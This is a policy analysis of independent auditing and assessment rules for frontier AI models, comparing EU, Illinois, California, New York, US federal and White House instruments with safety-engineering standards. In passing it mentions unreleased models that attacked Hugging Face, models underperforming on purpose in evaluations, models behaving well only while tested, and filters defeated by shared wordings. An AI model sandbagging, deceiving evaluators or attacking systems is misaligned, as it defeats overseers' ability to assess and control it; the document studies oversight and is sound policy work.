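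The AI Office's legal powers make it less dependent on developers' goodwill, but it is part of the European Commission, which also makes Europe's industrial policy. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. New regulators normally begin this way, and the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it will also ask unwelcome questions.

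The British institute's November letter is some evidence that a state tester can speak frankly. In it, the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, which was awkward for a government that promotes AI. But according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, which supported his call for an international agreement. Publishing a finding that the prime minister wanted to keep quiet would be stronger evidence of independence.

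## Laws and pledges that call for independent assessment

Legislators can require developers to use outside assessors who don't work for the state. Illinois has passed a law that does so, companies that signed the European Union's code of practice have accepted a similar duty, and a bill in the US Congress would go further than either. Six technology companies have also promised outside assessment in a voluntary pledge. Under some of these texts, assessors judge whether a developer followed its own policy, while under others they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

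### Compliance with a policy and acceptable risk

Suppose a developer's policy is to ask each new model 100 questions about making biological weapons, and to release the model if it answers fewer than 90 correctly. A new model answers 85 correctly, and the company releases it. An auditor reads the records and correctly reports that the company followed its policy. Biologists might think that a model scoring 60 could already help someone build a weapon, but that wouldn't change the audit's result, because the auditor was asked only to check compliance, not to judge whether 90 was a sensible limit.

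In functional safety, this auditor's work would be called an audit, and judging whether the limit is appropriate would be part of an assessment. The audit would still catch a company that skipped the test or changed a score of 95 to 85, but it is easier to pass for companies that promise less.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, make large frontier developers publish and follow a safety framework. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. An early version of the RAISE Act required an annual audit, but the final text does not.

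Both laws require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this a self-described policy commitment, not an audit mandate. A developer could presumably comply by writing that it consults outsiders when it sees fit. But if its framework promises a particular outside review, the duty to follow the framework makes that promise legally binding. The law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its framework.

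Two other California bills concern the assessors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers who chose certification would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of auditor misconduct. That would provide some of the supervision of assessors that ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 largely leave to the market. Neither bill had given California an audit requirement by July 2026, when DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois law as the only American AI law with one.

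### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in the summer of 2026. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party for an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor examines whether the developer complied with the act and whether its internal controls support compliance. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

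The act defines independence mainly in financial terms. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other beyond payment for the audit, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules would allow Anthropic to pay Accenture a fixed fee. It is less clear whether Accenture's separate business selling services built on Claude would count as a financial interest. The developer also chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire it again. The same arrangement gave Gujarat's auditors a reason to be lenient.

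Auditors get better access than most outside evaluators have negotiated. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, they may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. They must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a guide by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The developer must also keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, according to DLA Piper.

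Supporters see this as a move away from relying on developers' own claims. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that companies must now show that their processes work as intended, whereas earlier laws only required them to document those processes. Akerman is more reserved because the act sets no safety standard of its own and leaves the public to judge what developers disclose. An Illinois auditor would therefore give the developer in the example above a clean report.

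Some in the industry object to the growing number of state laws. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules could impose particularly heavy costs on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a weak objection to the audit duty, which applies only to large frontier developers.

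### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Signatories must test these models themselves and also "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*).

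According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer needs an external evaluator unless it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

The "similarly safe" exception relies partly on comparing benchmark scores. These mostly measure ability, so two models with similar scores could still differ in how often they deceive users or exceed their instructions. The other exception could apply often, because qualified evaluators are scarce. The European think tank interface argued that a developer should qualify for it only after a four-week search for an evaluator had failed. It reasoned that a firm rule would assure new evaluators of a market, and it wanted the EU's AI Office to accredit them. During the drafting, industry lobbyists objected that the Code expected developers to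 give evaluators far more time, computing power and access than was normal practice.

Under the Code, external evaluators run tests, but the developer estimates how likely and how severe each risk is and decides whether to accept it. The AI Office can challenge that decision. The duty's wording leaves open how separate an "independent" evaluator must be, and whether one that does other business with the developer would qualify.

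The Code's first draft gave the state a larger role. It called for independent expert testing before deployment and named the AI Office as a possible tester, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most demanding text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is not yet law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would create two layers of outside scrutiny.

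Large frontier developers would need an annual audit of whether they comply with their own frameworks, on terms close to those in Illinois. These developers are companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The audits would start a year after enactment, or later for companies that qualify later.

Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need an independent verification organisation. This organisation would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". In the bioweapons example, it would have to consider whether the limit of 90 correct answers was safe. It would also cover models that the company uses only internally, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

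The developer would choose and pay a verifier licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security. To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods for approval. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding to the Under Secretary, so it is unclear whether an evaluator that relied on AI developers for all its other income would meet them.

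Assessment would then work as follows:

1. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company's management can't withhold bad news from the government.
2. The developer has 14 days to describe how it is correcting any faults.
3. Within seven days, the verifier gives an opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Officials can challenge a redaction that they think is too broad.

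If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a new finding.

The bill also gives verifiers a reason to be strict. They could lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless they had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require a different verifier to carry them out. It also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing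 the licence would be a much greater concern for them than paying damages.

The bill's definition of acceptable risk is more questionable. It treats mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion a year and had a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so a verifier who only compared the two amounts would pass the model. By contrast, the fixed limit in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case stays the same however useful a model is. Congress would at least be setting the test, as Khlaaf and Myers West think elected representatives should, but private verifiers would decide how much benefit justifies a risk to people who may not share in the benefits.

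### Support for the bill and its prospects

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft that the same sponsors released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would have required large developers to hire a licensed verifier to check compliance and adequacy, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The July bill would require a judgement of adequacy only for very large developers.

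Some critics welcomed the revision. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called it "meaningfully better", and Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, praised its strong auditing provisions, though both still wanted changes. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates supported third-party auditing. Developers may find it easier to support compliance audits, which don't challenge their thresholds, than verifiers who can call those thresholds inadequate.

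The main dispute is over state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued in the December debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections instead of eliminating them. The sponsors have moved towards this view. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, according to a summary Trahan released on 19 November, state laws more protective than the bill would survive. The sponsors had not released the full revised text by the end of November.

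The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

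### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The signatories promised four layers of control: technical controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. This resembles the three lines model with an outsider added. The outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company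 decides what the controls are intended to do, so a filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests would be operating as intended if it stopped half.

The clause on outside auditors calls for independence but does not define it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not provide for a common or government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree its own terms, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done in their schemes for embedded evaluators.

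Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring is less enthusiastic. It notes that in June the president had ordered a voluntary system for the government to scrutinise models before release, and that the Accord's "self-policing" apparently went in the other direction. The signatories acknowledged that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law.

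### The instruments compared

| Question | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (licensed verifiers) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary code under a binding law | Binding law; audits from 2028 | Binding laws | Bill | Pledge |
| Who appoints and pays the assessor? | Developer appoints | Developer; fee can't depend on the result | No outside assessor required | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer appoints |
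| Who sets the criteria? | Developer, within the Code's rules | State sets duties; developer writes its framework | Developer writes its framework | Congress sets the test; verifier proposes methods for approval | Developer |
| What may the assessor see? | The model, for testing | All reasonably necessary material | Not applicable | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Not specified |
| Who reaches the verdict? | Evaluator on test results; developer on risk | Auditor, on compliance | Developer | Verifier, on whether risk mitigation is acceptable | Outsider, on whether controls work as intended |
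| Can the verdict stop release? | No, though the AI Office can restrict a model | No | No outside verdict | Not directly; it can lead to an emergency order | No |
| Who may publish it? | Developer, in summary | Developer must, with redactions | Developer publishes its own assessments | Developer must, with redactions that officials can challenge | Not specified |

The FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. IEC 61508 requires an assessor from an independent organisation for a novel system that could kill even several people. A licensed verifier would meet that requirement, as would most auditors who satisfied the Illinois rules. An outside company hired under the EU Code or the Accord would usually meet it too, although neither text guarantees this. California and New York require no separation between assessor and developer.

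Under IEC 61508, the independent assessor also judges safety before the hazard is present. Of these laws and pledges, only the FRONTIER Act has an outsider judge safety, and it does not require the developer to wait for that judgement before releasing a model. A company could release a new model the day after its verifier's report, and the next regular report might be six months away.

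## What an independence requirement for frontier models would have to specify

No law in force makes a developer wait for an independent safety judgement before it uses or releases a model. A legislature that wanted such a rule couldn't simply copy IEC 61508, because the standard's best-known way of deciding how independent an assessor must be uses the safety integrity level (SIL), which doesn't fit frontier models.

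### Grading independence without SILs

IEC defines each SIL by a target failure measure for a particular safety function. It has one table of targets for functions that seldom act and another for those that act often or continuously. Engineers can therefore say what a relief valve is for, estimate how often the plant will need it, and limit how often it may fail. A general-purpose model has no single function. Its users ask for recipes, legal advice and code, and no specification defines the correct response to every request.

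A developer could define a function for one safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Suppose, with invented figures, that the filter misses 5 of 1,000 test requests. For a valve, a failure rate of 0.5% would fall within SIL 2. But unlike a valve, the filter faces people who are trying to defeat it. Someone who finds a wording that gets past the filter can reuse and share it, so the filter may fail almost every time against that person. The failure rate on test requests is therefore a poor guide to how often the filter would fail against such people.

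The other independence table in IEC 61508 avoids this problem because it is based only on the consequences of the safety system failing, however unlikely that failure is. This approach carries over fairly well to frontier models, since developers already describe the harms they fear. A biological attack that killed thousands would fall in the highest consequence class, D, which requires an independent organisation even for a familiar design.

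The table is less useful for telling frontier models apart. In theory almost any of them could contribute to an attack with many deaths, so a strict reading would put them all in class D, including a small model that provides less information than a textbook. A rule-maker could instead count only the harms that a particular model can contribute to. But then someone would have to assess the model's abilities before knowing how independent the assessor should be, and a developer that underrated its model would also get weaker scrutiny. ISO 26262 largely solves the same problem by requiring its most independent review for every hazard analysis. The equivalent for AI would be an outside check on any claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

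### Four levels of assurance

The most developed proposal for AI starts from a different question, how much confidence an audit can justify. Brundage and colleagues answer it with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Brundage has a stake in the subject, since he co-founded a non-profit that, according to his *The Launch of AVERI*, works to make third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models.

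| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost | Feasible (January 2026 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Parts of the model's internal workings, samples of training records, full safety cases, decision records and staff | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
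| AAL-3 | All models, processes and decisions, with continuous monitoring over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

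Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels depended on heavy investment starting soon. They recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon.

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude after three weeks that it had found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests, which could reveal that the company had reported only the favourable ones. A company that hid a whole training run could still deceive this auditor, but probably not an auditor working at AAL-3. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can, such as two governments checking each other's compliance with an agreement.

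The paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic has since given METR access close to an employee's, which probably brings METR's work there nearer to AAL-2. However, AAL-2 calls for accredited auditors, and frontier AI has no established accreditation scheme.

### Shares, expiry and an auditor of auditors

The proposal's rule on shares is looser than the accountants' ban. A lead auditor may not directly own shares in the company under audit, but other team members may if they disclose their holdings. Brundage and colleagues worry that a complete ban would leave too few experts. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved financial audits. Signing would make the lead auditor accountable, but it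 would still allow the subcontractor to own shares.

Audit findings would also expire. Each would list the conditions it depended on, such as the model version, safety settings and the ways people can use the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviewed the change. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happened, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. There is no consensus yet on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review.

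A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting oversight board, would accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. A government would approve the non-profit's standards. The non-profit could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as Gujarat's back-checks repeated pollution readings. Individual auditors would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add a specialism such as biosecurity. This scheme would be stricter than the car industry's, which does not require accreditation.

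### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have already written a standard for themselves. AEF-1, published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations, and the AI Evaluator Forum recommends it as a basis for contracts with developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, it covers the following:

- Payment must not depend on the results.
- Evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.
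- Evaluators choose their own methods, measures and criteria for success.
- Reports identify the evaluator, the scope of the work, and any limits on access or publication.

Transluce's published terms with OpenAI contain much of the information in the last item. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't give the evaluator more access. An evaluator could presumably meet the disclosure condition by reporting that the developer had refused to show it any unreleased models.

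Brundage and METR's Beth Barnes helped write the standard, so assessors have largely written their own rules. They know best where contracts go wrong, but they also have a reason to leave out conditions that would disqualify them. A separate body would need to check whether assessors comply with the standard.

### Confidence and separation

The AALs grade confidence in an audit, whereas IEC 61508 grades the assessor's separation from the work. The 1997 draft of IEC 61508 gives every assessor the same right to information, from a colleague on another project to an outside company. Under the AALs, every auditor is a third party, and the levels differ mainly in how much the auditor can see and verify.

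The two scales overlap, because Brundage and colleagues also tighten the rules on independence at higher levels. At AAL-3, for example, the money must come from someone other than the company under audit. But a legislature would still need to set a minimum on both scales. If a law required only an "independent organisation", a developer could hire a wholly separate company and give it three weeks with the public product. If it required only deep access, the developer's own safety staff would qualify. The legislature would also need a rule on release authority, because neither scale gives the assessor power to stop a release.

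### A model just below the threshold

Suppose a developer's policy treats a model as dangerous if it enables at least 30% of people without biological training to plan a key step in making a weapon. Suppose also that the company gives the model to 50 such people and 13 of them (26%) succeed. With so few participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 40%, and two more successes would have put the model at the threshold, so someone has to decide whether the result is low enough.

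At present, the developer's staff make the judgement. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a typical process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, with third parties involved "where appropriate". The company also sets the threshold, here 30%. If its executives accept that the model is below that threshold, they can release it the same day without the safeguards the policy requires above it. An outside evaluator may have run its own tests and may object publicly if its contract allows, but it can't stop the release.

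At the second assurance level, an accredited auditor would spend months at the company. The auditor could repeat some of the trials, check whether staff had left out any participants, read the record of the decision to accept 26%, and look for signs that the model had underperformed on purpose. It might report that 50 people were too few to distinguish 26% from 30%, or that the trial had tested the wrong step. But its criteria would come from the company's policy, regulations and industry practice, which contain few firm limits on risk. The board and executives would receive the full report, as would a regulator in some cases, but the executives could still release the model.

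**A rule modelled on consequence class D.** This rule is the author's own and appears in no law or standard. Because a mistake could lead to very many deaths, an independent organisation would have to judge the evidence whatever the trial result, be it 6%, 26% or 60%. The developer would therefore gain nothing by landing just below its own threshold. The assessors could question everyone involved and see all relevant information. Like assessors at a process plant, they would examine the specification as well as the results, so the developer would have to explain why 30% was a safe limit. They would also have to finish before the hazard was present, which could mean before employees started using the model.

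In this case, the assessors might ask for a larger trial. That trial would need about 600 participants to show that a rate of 26% was clearly below 30%, so they might instead accept the model on condition that the company applied the safeguards meant for models above the threshold.

Under an exact copy of IEC 61508, assessors would have to rely heavily on their own judgement, because nobody has written a detailed public standard for biological risk from AI. They could also only make recommendations, and some internal units would count as independent organisations. The constructed rule therefore requires the assessor to come from outside the company, because the chief executives of frontier developers control release. It also requires a public authority to accept the assessor's report before anyone uses the model.

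### Practical objections

If an audit took months, the developer could release a newer model before it finished. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release its successor in October. Auditors could save time by examining a company's test methods, safeguards and governance in advance, then checking only what was new in each model. IEC 61508 similarly lets assessors examine the phases of a project one at a time. Some delay would remain, and it would be a real loss if the model could have helped doctors or people defending computer networks. In the example, that loss would have to be weighed against the risk of releasing a model on a result that could easily be due to chance.

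Better technology may eventually reduce the risk of leaks. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system in which secure hardware protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else, but they still need too much computing power to use at scale. For now, developers would have to rely mainly on background checks, controlled devices and dividing secrets among auditors. Developers could also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, and disputes to go to arbitration.

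The shortage of qualified people is a stronger objection, and a good reason to introduce the requirement gradually. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the profession can supply encourages auditors to cut corners. They suggest using academics and letting people without accreditation do limited technical work under a lead auditor. Government institutes are also trying to help. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance on automated tests of language models. UK AISI reports that France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify which findings would affect a decision. In the example, evaluators would concentrate on the trial that came close to the threshold.

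Auditors may also decline to assess the most dangerous models for fear of a ruinous lawsuit. Legal protection for auditors who work in good faith would make them more willing, but if it were too broad, it might leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm from risks that the audit missed.

One fair objection to mandatory audits is that they often become box-ticking. Companies learn to satisfy the checklist, and standards that take years to revise fall behind models that change within months. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the law to set the goals of an audit and auditors to choose the methods. An overseer could test the quality of audits by checking whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Finance gives only limited reassurance, since an overseer can evidently find poor work without eliminating it. The American oversight board found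 deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected for 2022, twenty years after Congress created it.

The overseer could come under the influence of AI companies, auditors or a government. Brundage and colleagues propose varied funding, many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments with the power to appoint and remove them. These measures would make it harder for any one company, auditor or government to take control, but they would also require agreement between governments with different views on AI, including some that want their own developers to win.

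*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a newsletter article from the AI policy organisation Fathom, points out that a system that passed an audit last month may behave differently today, and that the same input can produce different outputs by chance. Expiring certificates and repeated tests address both problems, provided the developer has to report changes. Even small changes can matter, because a new tool or a weaker filter can make the same model more dangerous.

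A model that behaves well only while being tested is a harder problem. Records of its ordinary use would give auditors a better chance of catching this behavior, but nobody can yet rule it out. The developer's own tests have the same weakness.

### Choices a rule-maker can't avoid

The law would have to specify which models need an independent assessor. A threshold based on the developer's revenue or spending is easy to check but could miss a cheap and dangerous model. A threshold based on performance follows the danger more closely. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems within a year of the state of the art, so a model can drop out of the definition when its rivals improve, even though it can still do just as much harm. The developer's own danger threshold is the worst trigger, because the assessor would arrive only after the developer had judged the model dangerous. A broad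 trigger based on performance, with an outside check on any claim that a model is too weak to need full assessment, would avoid the worst of these problems.

Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private organisations find efficient ways to stay below it. In the example, a public authority would decide how much a model may increase an untrained person's chance of making a weapon, and experts would decide whether a trial with 50 people could measure that increase. If the law sets no limit, the assessor or the developer has to choose one.

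A rule that covered only release would have missed the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face. A rule that also covered internal use would require earlier checks, perhaps before a model could use outside tools or before many employees could work with it. Developers make many versions of each model, so fully assessing every version would be impractical. Embedded evaluators could watch routine training and call for a full assessment when a model gained an important new ability.

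Finally, the law must say who can block a model's release, because otherwise the developer's chief executive keeps that authority. If the law leaves the decision with the developer, it could at least require the board to publish its reasons for overruling an assessor. If the law forbids release without the assessor's acceptance, a private organisation gains a veto, so developers would need a quick way to appeal. If a public authority decides, as in aviation, it needs enough experts of its own to understand the assessor's report and, if necessary, disagree with it.
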